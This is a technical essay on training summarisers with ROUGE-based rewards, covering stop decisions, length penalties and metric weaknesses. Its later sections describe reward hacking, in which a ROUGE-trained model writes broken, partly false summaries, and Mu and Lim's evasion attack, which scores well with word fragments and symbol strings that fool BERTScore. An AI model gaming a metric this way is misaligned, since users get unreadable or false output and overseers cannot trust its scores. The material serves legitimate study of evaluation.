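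Position matching is the hardest reward to justify if the aim is a high ROUGE score, because it can reward an extractor for lowering that score. The best argument for it is that it teaches the extractor the journalist's sentence order, which the other rewards don't account for. None of these studies tested whether readers notice the difference.

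## Teaching the extractor when to stop

In most games the rules end an episode, for example when a player wins. Chen and Bansal point out that summarisation has no such rule, because the right length depends on what readers want the summary for. They therefore let their extractor choose a stop action at any step. The return of that action is the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary, since no further actions follow it.

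### When another sentence pays

Write *R* for the ROUGE-1 score of the summary so far, *R′* for the score after one more sentence, and *q* for that sentence's own reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, picking the sentence and then stopping beats stopping now if

$$q + 0.95\,R' > R$$

In the constructed example from the previous section, the extractor has picked a and b, which match both reference sentences, and ROUGE-1 is 0.55. A third pick has no reference sentence left to match, so *q* is zero, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the pick beats stopping only if *R′* exceeds 0.55/0.95 = 0.579. A ten-word sentence that matches three more reference words raises ROUGE-1 to 0.56, but its return is only 0.53, so the extractor does better by stopping. With four new matches, ROUGE-1 reaches 0.60 and the extractor does better by adding the sentence. At the released code's default discount factor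 of 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.556 and three matches are enough. The discount factor acts as a small length penalty, although the reward rule has no explicit length term.

The incentive is the opposite while the reference still has unmatched sentences, as with the weak sentence c in the previous section. When the extractor has picked only a, adding c is worthwhile as long as ROUGE-1 stays above 0.21, just over half its current value of 0.40.

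Together, these incentives push the number of picks towards the number of sentences in the reference. The extractor has no access to the reference, so it has to estimate that number from the article, and overestimating reduces the reward less than underestimating. Suppose another pick would earn 0.3 only if the reference has a further sentence, and would leave ROUGE-1 at 0.55 either way. Continuing loses 5% of 0.55, or 0.0275, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a further sentence is above 9%. If the pick would lower ROUGE-1 to 0.50, the chance has to be above 25%.

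We would therefore expect an extractor with these rewards to pick slightly too many sentences. Both sample summaries in Chen and Bansal's supplement fit this. The extractor picked four sentences for each article, but the reference summary has three for the article about the rowers and two for an article about a television film on the sitcom *Full House*. The last sentence picked for the *Full House* article was rewritten as "casting will begin immediately". Two examples are anecdotal evidence, and the paper does not report average lengths.

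### Why the reward starts low

Chen and Bansal add the stop action only when reinforcement learning begins, so pretraining does not teach the extractor when to stop. An episode can therefore run through much of the article, but it does end, because the extractor cannot pick a sentence twice and eventually has only the stop action left.

In the supplement's learning curve, the average reward starts low, rises quickly once the extractor learns to use the stop action, and then levels off. Chen and Bansal explain that the extractor at first keeps picking surplus sentences, which earn zero and pull the average down.

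The released code suggests a slightly different explanation. The average reward it logs is the ROUGE-1 score at the stop action, without the rewards for individual sentences. If the curve plots that average, it excludes the zeros, and surplus sentences lower it by making the summary too long. In the constructed example, a summary of twelve ten-word sentences would score only 0.29 even if it contained all 20 words of the reference.

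Either way, the returns strongly favour learning to stop. If the first two of those twelve picks are a and b, the third has a return of 0.95¹⁰ × 0.29 = 0.17, whereas stopping there would have earned 0.55. Few choices in an episode affect the return this much, which probably explains why the curve rises so quickly.

### How standardising the returns affects the stop action

What standardisation does to the stop action is an inference from Chen and Bansal's code, since no published experiment has measured it.

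When the extractor picks a, then b, then stops, the three returns are 1.57, 1.02 and 0.55. If these were the only returns in the batch, standardising would turn them into 1.02, −0.05 and −0.97. The stop action gets the lowest value even though stopping was the right choice. A trained critic corrects for this, as in the earlier worked update, but with a new critic that predicts about zero for every state, the update makes stopping less likely.

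This is mostly noise, although it looks like a bias against stopping. Subtracting the batch mean hardly changes the average update, because the mean is nearly a valid baseline. Suppose that after a and b the extractor stops with probability one half, and otherwise adds a ten-word sentence with no new matches. That sentence lowers ROUGE-1 to 0.44 and has a return of 0.42, which becomes −1.23 on the same standardised scale. When the extractor samples a stop, the update lowers the network's internal score for stopping by 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.49. When it samples the extra sentence, the update makes that sentence less likely and so raises the score for stopping by 1.23 × 0.5 = 0.62. The average change is +0.06, which correctly favours stopping, but half the updates lower the score.

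Once the critic has learned that such late states are worth about −1.10, both samples raise the score for stopping by 0.06. Until then, the extractor needs many samples to learn when to stop, and the length of its summaries may vary a good deal between stages of training.

### MemSum and the separate stop probability

*MemSum* (Gu, Ash and Hahnloser, 2022) separates the decision to stop from the choice of the next sentence. Its extractor is for long documents such as scientific papers. At each step it uses the text of each sentence, the rest of the document and the sentences it has already picked. It first computes a probability of stopping, and picks another sentence only if this probability is below a threshold.

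An episode with *T* picks has *T* + 1 actions, including the stop. The paper's first version, *MemSum* (2021), gives every one of them the same return:

$$G_t = \frac{r}{T+1}$$

where *r* is the ROUGE score of the finished summary. There is no critic and no other baseline. The training episodes are also not samples from the current policy. The program prepares summaries with high ROUGE scores in advance and trains the extractor to reproduce them, with more weight on those with a higher return. Like the method of Narayan and colleagues, this is close to supervised learning.

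Gu and colleagues compared this design with two alternatives on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers whose abstracts serve as the reference summaries. One adds a STOP sentence to the document and ends the summary when the extractor selects it. The other always extracts seven sentences.

| Stop decision | Average sentences | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stop probability | 6.0 | 49.25 |
| Selectable STOP sentence | 3.9 | 47.18 |
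| Always seven sentences | 7 | 48.25 |

These figures come from the 2021 version, and later work reports the same main score of 49.25 for the 2022 version. The STOP sentence did worse than having no stop decision. This matters for Chen and Bansal's extractor because its stop action is also an extra item in the candidate list.

*MemSum* attributes the short summaries to STOP occurring in every training episode, whereas any real sentence occurs in far fewer. This is plausible because the reward is never negative and the update rule subtracts no baseline, so every episode pushes up the probability of STOP.

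But the separate stop probability also receives a positive signal at the end of every episode. In either design, an episode with six picks contains six rewarded decisions to continue and one rewarded decision to stop. With enough data and a flexible enough network, both designs would learn the same probability of stopping in a given state, which is the weighted share of training episodes that stop there.

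The two designs can still lead to different choices. Suppose 30% of the training episodes stop in a given state, and the other 70% continue with one of seven sentences, each equally often. The separate stop probability is 0.3, so an extractor with a stopping threshold of 0.6 continues. In the other design, STOP has a probability of 0.3 and each sentence has 0.1. An extractor that takes the most probable item therefore stops, although 70% of the training episodes continue.

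Splitting the probability among sentences in this way would produce short summaries even if the network had learned every probability correctly. The effect is worse in long documents, which usually contain many sentences of similar value. The separate stop probability has another advantage in this comparison because Gu and colleagues tuned its threshold on validation data. A simple test would keep the STOP sentence but let the extractor stop only when STOP's probability exceeds a tuned threshold. If this recovered most of the lost ROUGE, the problem would lie in how the model chooses, not in how often STOP occurs in training.

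The problem is probably milder for Chen and Bansal. Their extractor learns from its own samples, including poor ones, with a critic as the baseline. This training concentrates probability on the best action instead of copying how often good summaries stop at a given point. Their sample summaries are also too long rather than too short.

### Length penalties

Dividing the reward by *T* + 1 penalises length, severely so if applied as written. The table shows how high ROUGE-1 would have to rise from 0.55 after two picks to justify a third, assuming the extractor stops immediately afterwards.

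| Reward rule | ROUGE-1 needed |
|---|---|
| Final score only, no discounting | 0.550 |
| Change in score, as Bae and colleagues implement it | 0.552 |
| Position-matched, no reference sentence left, discount factor 0.99 | 0.556 |
| Position-matched, no reference sentence left, discount factor 0.95 | 0.579 |
| Final score divided by *T* + 1 | 0.733 |

The F1 score already penalises surplus words. Adding a sentence raises ROUGE-1 F1 only if the share of its words that are new matches is more than half the current score, or more than 27.5% when the score is 0.55. Adding an explicit penalty may make an extractor stop while useful sentences remain. In the constructed example, a alone has a reward of 0.40/2 = 0.20, and a with b has a reward of 0.55/3 = 0.18. An extractor that maximised this reward over all possible summaries would leave out b, although b raises ROUGE-1 by 15 points.

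*MemSum* nevertheless picks six sentences on average, probably because the prepared training episodes include few very short summaries. The penalty only changes how much weight each prepared summary gets. Suppose two of them begin with the same three sentences and both score 0.5, but one stops there and the other adds three more. Their weights are 0.5/4 = 0.125 and 0.5/7 = 0.071, so the learned probability of stopping after the third sentence is 0.125/(0.125 + 0.071) = 0.64. Without the penalty, it would be 0.50. With a stopping threshold of 0.6, the penalty makes the extractor stop after three sentences, but lowering the threshold to just under 0.5 would do the same without the penalty.

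*GoSum* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that the penalty is unnecessary. Its extractor uses a similar stop probability and prepared summaries, and its reward is the plain average of three ROUGE scores. The extractor also uses a graph of each paper's sections and sentences. The full system scored 49.83 on PubMed, and a version without the graph or any section information scored 49.22, practically the same as MemSum's 49.25. The two systems may differ in other details, so this is only a rough comparison.

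Bian and colleagues also trained their extractor with every reward set to 1, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 49.83 to 49.64. This constant reward is still informative, unlike the one in Choshen and colleagues' translation experiment, because the search for training summaries has already removed the poor ones. Training on only the best summary for each paper gave a ROUGE-1 of 49.10, so using several good summaries helped more than weighting them by their scores.

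When such a system stops extracting depends heavily on how the search prepares its training examples. Bian and colleagues limited the prepared summaries to seven sentences for PubMed and eight for arXiv, a second collection of scientific papers, while the reference summaries average 6.8 and 9.8 sentences. On arXiv, the extractor therefore never trains on a summary with as many sentences as the average reference, although the sentences it extracts may be longer than those in an abstract.

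### Thresholds and fixed lengths

According to Chen and Bansal, a learned stop action avoids having to tune the number of sentences for each dataset. Stopping based on a probability reintroduces a setting of this kind, the threshold. Bian and colleagues use a threshold of 0.6 for PubMed and 0.45 for arXiv, and the usage example for the released PubMed model of *MemSum* combines a threshold of 0.6 with a maximum of seven sentences. A threshold is still more flexible than a fixed length, because it lets the length vary between documents.

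How much that flexibility helps is less clear. MemSum scored one ROUGE-1 point higher with a learned stop than when it always extracted seven sentences, but its summaries were also one sentence shorter on average. Some of the gain may come from extracting fewer sentences, and a fixed length of six would recover that part. Comparing the learned stop with the best fixed length would show how much of the gain comes from adapting the length to each document.

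Human ratings are also inconclusive. Gu and colleagues asked four people to compare MemSum with NeuSum, an earlier extractor that also takes its previous picks into account. MemSum chose its own length in one experiment and always extracted seven sentences in the other. In both, the raters found MemSum's summaries significantly less redundant, but the difference in overall quality was not statistically significant.

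Junker (2025), in *ReproHum #0729-04*, repeated the overall-quality comparison from the seven-sentence experiment with four new raters and the same 63 papers. MemSum's average rank was 1.49 and NeuSum's was 1.46, where 1 is best, compared with 1.38 and 1.57 in the original study. In more than half the pairs, the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences, so the raters often saw little difference between them. None of these experiments compared MemSum with and without its stop decision, so they don't show whether readers prefer the summary lengths it produces.

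### Signs of a badly trained stop decision

The table lists faults that a developer can detect from training logs and a sample of summaries. The causes and remedies follow from the mechanisms above, and most still need testing.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries run through much of the article and ROUGE-1 stays low | The extractor rarely samples the stop action | Add a stop label to the end of each pretraining example, and cap the number of picks |
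| Sentence rewards rise while the final ROUGE-1 score falls | Weak sentences earn position-matched rewards | Reward each pick by the change in summary score |
| Summaries are much shorter than the references, with high precision and low recall | Stopping competes with many similar sentences, or the length penalty is too strong | Use a separate stop probability with a tuned threshold, and weaken or remove the penalty |
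| The average length swings widely early in training | The critic has not yet learned that late states are worth less | Train the critic alone for a while first, or use larger batches |
| Nearly every summary has the same number of sentences | The stop decision does not respond to the document | Compare it with the best fixed length, and use that if it scores as well |
| Lengths are wrong only on a new collection | The threshold suited the old collection | Tune the threshold again on validation data from the new one |

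A low ROUGE score can also come from poor sentence choices, which none of these changes would fix. To check whether stopping or sentence choice is the problem, a developer can block the stop action on validation articles, let the extractor make a few more picks, and calculate ROUGE-1 after each pick. In the constructed example, the scores would be 0.40 after a, 0.55 after b and 0.44 after a useless third sentence, so the extractor should stop after b. If the extractor usually stops close to the best point for its own sequence of picks, a better stop decision would gain little, and the developer should work on sentence selection.

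## How a bad summary can get a high ROUGE score

ROUGE only measures overlap with a reference summary, so a false or unreadable summary can score highly if it shares enough words with the reference. In every training method described so far, a higher ROUGE score counts as a better result, but the metric has these weaknesses even when no model is trained on it.

### Three sentences about the mayor

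The table below scores three candidates against the earlier reference, "police did not arrest the mayor". The first candidate is false, the second is true, and the third is the reference with its words in reverse order. The last column averages the three F1 scores, as Narayan and colleagues did for their reward.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "police did arrest the mayor" | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
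| "officers left the mayor free" | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| "mayor the arrest not did police" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The false sentence scores far higher than the true one on every variant because it lacks only the word "not", and ROUGE gives every word the same weight. "Police did not arrest mayor" leaves out "the" instead and is still clear, but it gets the same three scores as the false sentence.

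ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so the reversed string gets a perfect score. ROUGE-2 gives it zero because it contains none of the original word pairs, but ROUGE-2 only checks neighbouring words. "The mayor did not arrest police" keeps three of the five pairs and scores 0.60, although the mayor and the police have swapped roles. ROUGE-L checks order across the whole sentence but allows gaps, which is why the missing "not" lowers the score so little. None of the three metrics can match "officers" with "police", or "left free" with "did not arrest". Even when the three scores are averaged, the paraphrase scores below the reversed string.

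Real summarisers make mistakes like the one in the first candidate. Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 summaries by abstractive models and found factual errors in 60 of them. One article was about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a gunman at his school, but the model's summary described Olson as the person who opened fire.

The scoring program's settings can make this worse. Some programs remove stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "did") before comparing the texts. Stopword lists usually include "not". When they do, the reference and the false sentence both shrink to "police arrest mayor", and the false sentence gets a perfect score. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE and found that only 5% list their settings.

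Grusky also scored the first three sentences of CNN/Daily Mail articles under different settings. Removing stopwords lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.21 points, and stemming, which lets "arrested" match "arrest", raised it by 1.68. For comparison, the top five models on this dataset differed by 0.50 points on average. A popular but faulty package and carefully chosen settings raised the same three-sentence baseline's score from 40.34 to 73.89. That increase is a fault of software and reporting, not of ROUGE's definition, but most readers of a paper cannot tell the difference.

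### Longer summaries

Researchers moved from recall to F1 partly because they expected F1 to penalise long summaries, which it does only beyond a certain length. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, varied the length of summaries from four systems on CNN/Daily Mail, where the references average only about 55 words. ROUGE F1 first rose steeply and then slowly declined, and no system scored better above 100 words than it did below.

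Adding words to a summary raises its ROUGE score whenever the share of them that match the reference is more than half the current score. A weak summary with a score of 0.25 gains from any padding in which more than one word in eight matches, and words such as "the" and "of" can supply many of those matches. When Sun and colleagues picked whole sentences at random, 43-word summaries had a ROUGE-1 score of 24.5 and 85-word summaries had 29.6.

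To correct for length, they divided each system's score by the score of random sentences of the same total length:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 | Random sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 1.35 |
| See and colleagues' best model | 62 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 1.40 |
| A neural extractor | 82 | 40.9 | 29.6 | 1.38 |
| The same extractor, with its sentences compressed | 43 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 1.47 |

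Compression lowered the extractor's raw score by almost five points, and the opening sentences had a higher raw score than See and colleagues' model. The ratio reverses both results, but it may overcorrect because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a short summary can improve on random sentences more easily than a long one can.

Longer summaries may also deserve some of their higher scores, since they have room for more facts. In a small test with human raters, Sun and colleagues used the opening sentences of articles as summaries and raised the maximum length from 50 words to 110. The average informativeness rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7, while the verbosity rating hardly changed.

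Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tested whether longer summaries score higher because they are better or simply because they are longer. They shuffled summaries between articles so that length was unrelated to quality, and controlled for the lengths of the article and the reference. Moving a CNN/Daily Mail summary ten percentiles up the length ranking raised its predicted ROUGE-1 score by 0.72 points when it was paired with its own article and by 0.46 when it was paired with another. Most of the length effect on ROUGE-1 therefore doesn't depend on the summary being about the article. ROUGE-2 was much less affected, with gains of 0.39 for matched summaries and 0.03 for shuffled ones, presumably because unrelated texts share many single words but few word pairs.

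The effect is larger still for headlines. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) reports that copying about the first 18 words of the source scores 4.2 ROUGE-1 points more than copying the first eight, the usual baseline. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), by contrast, found two CNN/Daily Mail systems with very similar ROUGE-1 scores, although one wrote summaries around 40% longer than the other's, a difference that would probably matter to a reader in a hurry.

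A summariser trained on ROUGE can therefore gain some reward by learning which summary length scores well, without getting better at choosing or wording the content.

### One reference out of many

ROUGE also treats one journalist's choice of facts as the right answer. Kryściński and colleagues asked people to summarise 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, of which 5.4 were marked by at least one person and only 0.6 by at least three. When the summary had to answer three given questions, the 0.6 rose to 1.4. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the task not specifying what the reader wants to know.

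One article was about an auction at which the illuminated letters from Yankee Stadium failed to sell. One person's summary mentioned the baseball memorabilia also on sale, and another's mentioned that the owner wanted to pass the letters on to someone younger. Either summary would lose ROUGE points against a reference that contained the other detail.

Some references are also faulty. Kryściński and colleagues found problems such as leftover web code and links to other stories in 4.19% of the CNN/Daily Mail test set. For example, a reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with a pointer to a story about his team's Christmas party.

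Additional references give a summary more chances to match a sensible choice of facts or words, but they did not improve ROUGE-1's agreement with human ratings of relevance in a study by Kryściński and colleagues. The study used summaries of 100 articles by 13 systems, with each summary rated by five judges. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the relevance ratings was 0.07 with one reference and 0.05 with ten, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers call this result surprising. The additional references were written by the study's annotators instead of journalists, so a difference in style may have contributed, but the experiment gives no evidence that more references would fix the metric.

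### Copying, and the opening of a news story

If only exact words count, copying is safer than paraphrasing. *SummAE* (2019) reports that even human-written summaries scored unfairly low on ROUGE-2 because they paraphrased so much, and it omits that score from its results. A copied sentence scores well whenever the journalist's summary also stayed close to the article's wording, as with the highlight about the Chikungunya virus.

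Copying helps grammar and accuracy, but ROUGE rewards it for matching the reference summary's exact words, so a model gets no credit for a shorter or clearer wording of the same fact.

News articles make copying easier because they put the main facts first. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to select the most important sentences of 100 articles, nearly 60% of the selections were in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. This is why a summary that copies the first three sentences is hard to beat. It scored 40.24 on ROUGE-1 in this study, and the ten abstractive models scored between 39.53 and 41.53.

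Kryściński and colleagues then scored the same models with the article's first three sentences as the reference. Chen and Bansal's reranked system scored 55.87 on ROUGE-1, up from 40.88 against the real reference, and BanditSum scored 73.10, up from 41.41.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since a summary and the opening of the same article share names and topics, and a good summary of a news story often should use the opening. The models may therefore have chosen well, but the figures show that a model can reach a typical score without learning much about which information matters. Such a model would probably do worse on books or legal documents, which aren't laid out like news stories.

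### A system that scores well without writing summaries

The weaknesses above could be harmless if they affected only a few summaries or cancelled out on average. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a system that exploits them for every article. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network reads the article and predicts, for each word, whether the reference will contain it not at all, once or twice.
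2. The program finds the longest unbroken run of predicted words in the article and copies it to the output.
3. It removes the copied words from its list and repeats the search until the longest run has fewer than three words.

The first step aims at ROUGE-1. Copying whole runs also preserves word pairs for ROUGE-2 and some of the order for ROUGE-L. The system can use only words from the article, but Mu and Lim estimate that three-quarters of the words in a reference also occur there. (Chen and Bansal's figures imply nearly nine-tenths, so the two papers probably count differently.)

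The output does not read like a summary. For an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, it includes "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew." The full output scored 56.84 on ROUGE-1, while a readable summary of the same article by SimCLS, one of the strongest summarisers at the time, scored 55.45.

Results on the whole CNN/Daily Mail test set are similar:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
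|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| T5 | 43.52 | 21.55 | 40.69 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 |
| Fragments of at least three words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 |
| Fragments of at least two words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 |

The fragments score higher than every real summariser in the table on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but lower than T5, BART and SimCLS on ROUGE-2. Allowing shorter fragments adds matching words but relatively few matching pairs of adjacent words, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rise while ROUGE-2 falls.

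The exact ranking is uncertain. According to Grusky, the published SimCLS scores use stemming and those for T5 and BART do not, which can shift ROUGE-1 by more than the 1.5-point gap at the top of the table. The more important result is that broken text can score about as well as the best summaries, and this holds regardless of which system ranks first.

A patient reader could work out from the fragments that Pietersen scored 170 and that Flintoff thinks his time is running out. ROUGE was meant to approximate content coverage, and by that standard a fairly high score is defensible. But the fragments often leave out who did what, and they still score level with SimCLS, so ROUGE is clearly not measuring readability.

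A bad summary can still get a high score if ROUGE is replaced with a metric that uses a language model. BERTScore represents each token as a vector that depends on its context, pairs it with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities. Mu and Lim found that a single full stop, used as the whole summary, scores about 0.892 on average with the default settings, higher than the 0.8885 for SimCLS, the best real system in their comparison. All the real summarisers they list score between 0.864 and 0.889, so the useful part of the scale is very narrow.

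Mu and Lim also combined the two tricks by putting a long string of symbols, evolved by a search program to score well on BERTScore, in front of the fragments. BERTScore's underlying language model processes only the first 512 tokens, so the fragments don't affect that score, and ROUGE ignores the symbols. When the systems were ranked by ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore together, this output came second, behind SimCLS and ahead of BART. Averaging several metrics did not filter it out, though any reader would reject it at once, as would a simple check for strings of symbols.

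### Small damage to a copied passage

In *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023) tested metrics by slightly damaging summaries of British companies' annual reports and checking whether each summary's score fell.

For every ten tokens, the program either dropped a word, swapped two neighbouring words, or replaced a word with one predicted by the language model BERT. The table gives the percentage of summaries for which the original scored strictly higher than the damaged version. A metric that ranked the two at random, without ties, would get about 50%.

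| Metric | Word dropped | Words swapped | Word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| ROUGE-2 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 92.2 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| BERTScore | 60.8 | 63.0 | 66.8 |

ROUGE-1 gets zero for swapped words because swapping doesn't change the word counts, so the two versions in every pair get the same score. It also misses some dropped words, since dropping a word that isn't in the reference raises precision. ROUGE-2 is close to perfect, and BERTScore is not much better than chance.

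The test suits ROUGE-2 unusually well, so this result is less favourable to the metric than it looks. The references are sections of the reports themselves, and the summariser also copies a continuous passage, so if it has found the right passage, almost any change breaks an exact match. The test also counts every fall in score as a success, even when BERT's replacement is a harmless synonym, and it gives dropping "the" the same weight as dropping "not".

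Zmandar and colleagues conclude that ROUGE suits extractive summaries and model-based metrics suit abstractive ones. Their results support the claim about extractive summaries for small, random damage, but can't support the claim about abstractive ones because the experiment had no abstractive references. Their ROUGE scores may also be inaccurate, because Grusky tested a version of the scoring package they used and found that it got at least 93% of individual ROUGE-1 scores wrong.

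### How far the defence of ROUGE holds

The best argument for ROUGE is that Lin designed it to compare systems that had not trained on it. One summary may match words in the reference by chance and another may lose points for a good paraphrase, but these errors could largely cancel out over thousands of articles. This assumes that no system consistently writes bad text that scores well, which seems reasonable if nobody is trying to build such a system.

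Even so, errors cancel only if they affect all systems alike, which they don't when one system writes longer summaries or copies more than another. When Kryściński and colleagues compared rankings of systems by ROUGE with rankings by human judges, the rank correlation was about 0.3. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on roughly 65% of pairs of systems, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an imperfect test of the defence because some of the 13 systems, including BanditSum and Chen and Bansal's, had trained on ROUGE.

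Lin's own tests were more encouraging, but they used older systems and data. Bhandari and colleagues (2020) re-tested metrics on the outputs of top-scoring modern systems and found that conclusions from older datasets do not necessarily carry over to these systems.

A second argument is that extractors pick whole sentences, so they cannot produce a reversed word string or Mu and Lim's fragments, and each sentence is normally as grammatical as the article. Kryściński and colleagues' results fit this argument. Rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.49 for extractive systems and 0.28 to 0.32 for abstractive ones, though there were only three extractive systems.

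Extraction keeps individual sentences intact, but the summary as a whole can still be bad. An extractor can choose a length that raises its score, favour the opening of the article, or pick a sentence whose "he" refers to someone the summary never mentions. If an article reports a rumour that police arrested the mayor and denies it in the next sentence, extracting only the first sentence gives readers a false impression and may still earn a high score. Even the individual sentences are less protected when an abstractor rewrites them, as in Chen and Bansal's system.

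Mu and Lim accept that their attack has little bearing on the practical value of most existing summarisers, which learn by maximising likelihood rather than a metric score. This is not true of models trained on ROUGE, where a weakness in the metric is also a weakness in the reward. Their system shows that a fairly small network can find bad text that scores highly. Reinforcement learning won't necessarily find such text, though, because training usually starts from a fluent model and may never sample anything so broken.

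## What training on ROUGE does to summaries, as people judge them

Mu and Lim set out to write bad text that scores well. Ordinary reinforcement learning might produce such text unintentionally, and a few groups have used human raters to test whether it does. Most of their experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### One summariser, three objectives

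Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained the same word-by-word summariser in three ways. The first version used cross-entropy alone. The second started from the first and continued with self-critical training, with ROUGE-L as the reward. The third also started from the first, but minimised a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{cross-entropy}} \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

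Here γ is a mixing weight, not the discount factor. ROUGE scores depend little on fluency, so Paulus and colleagues hoped that some cross-entropy training on human-written text would keep the summaries natural.

The weight of 0.9984 on the reinforcement learning loss overstates how much it dominates cross-entropy, because the two losses have different scales. The reinforcement learning loss multiplies each log-probability by the gap in ROUGE between a sampled summary and the greedy one. If that gap is 0.05, each sampled word has a weight of about 0.05 and each reference word has a weight of 0.0016, which is still a ratio of about 31 to 1. However, the sign of the reinforcement learning term changes from sample to sample, so much of it probably cancels out, while cross-entropy always pulls the model towards human text.

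For the human evaluation, Paulus and colleagues randomly selected 100 CNN/Daily Mail test articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance. They saw the article, the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing where each summary came from.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
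| Cross-entropy only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. The paper gives no error bars, but the 2.6-point drop in readability is very unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 even if the ratings were as spread out as the scale allows and only the 100 articles counted as independent. The mixed model's 0.3-point lead over the cross-entropy model is much less certain.

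The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end of the summary. One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed a race because his car failed. The ROUGE-trained model's summary begins well, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races" and ends on the word "And". It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the cross-entropy model's summary.

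The broken summary also contains a false statement that helps its score. According to the reference summary, Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg all season. The ROUGE-trained model used nearly the same words but said that Button had out-qualified. The mixed model, which adds cross-entropy to the training objective, produced a readable summary of this article that scored 44.00, but it still has a factual error, because it makes Button somebody's team-mate.

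Rewarding matching word pairs did not prevent such faults. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly. ROUGE-2 was more useful for checking the model trained on ROUGE-L. That model beat the mixed one by 2.2 points on ROUGE-L but did not beat it on ROUGE-2, so its extra matches were mostly scattered words.

On *New York Times* articles, reinforcement learning alone raised ROUGE-1 from 44.26 to 47.22, and the mixed objective raised it to 47.03. Paulus and colleagues collected no human ratings of these summaries, so it is unclear whether the loss of readability extends beyond CNN/Daily Mail.

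### A formal definition of hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for when a proxy reward can mislead. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

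A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. ROUGE-L meets this definition whether the true reward is taken to be the raters' readability scores or their relevance scores. Moving from the cross-entropy model to the ROUGE-trained one raised ROUGE-L from 35.49 to 39.08, but lowered readability from 6.76 to 4.18 and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. Moving from the cross-entropy model to the mixed-objective one raised all three scores, but ROUGE-L is still hackable because the definition requires only one harmful change.

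Nearly every proxy reward is hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy can be any probability distribution over actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if the two rank all policies the same way.

Suppose that policies may toss a coin before they start, and that two rewards, here ROUGE and readers' ratings, are unhackable and neither is constant. The two rewards then share a best policy and a worst one. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, their value rises from the lowest to the highest under both rewards. Now take a summariser that matches the mixture with λ = 0.8 on ROUGE, but only the one with λ = 0.4 on readers' ratings. The mixture with λ = 0.6 has a lower ROUGE score than this summariser and a better rating. Switching from that mixture to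 the summariser therefore raises ROUGE and lowers the rating, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. Every policy must therefore match the same λ under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Safe proxies exist when the set of possible policies is finite. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never reverses the true order of two plans. Counting only the attic can reverse the order, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving things out is safe here only if together they matter no more than any single thing that remains. ROUGE omits a lot, because it largely leaves out readability and accuracy.

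ROUGE was therefore hackable before anyone trained on it. Skalse and colleagues stress that training on a hackable proxy may never reach the harmful policies, but Paulus and colleagues reached one through ordinary training that started from a working model.

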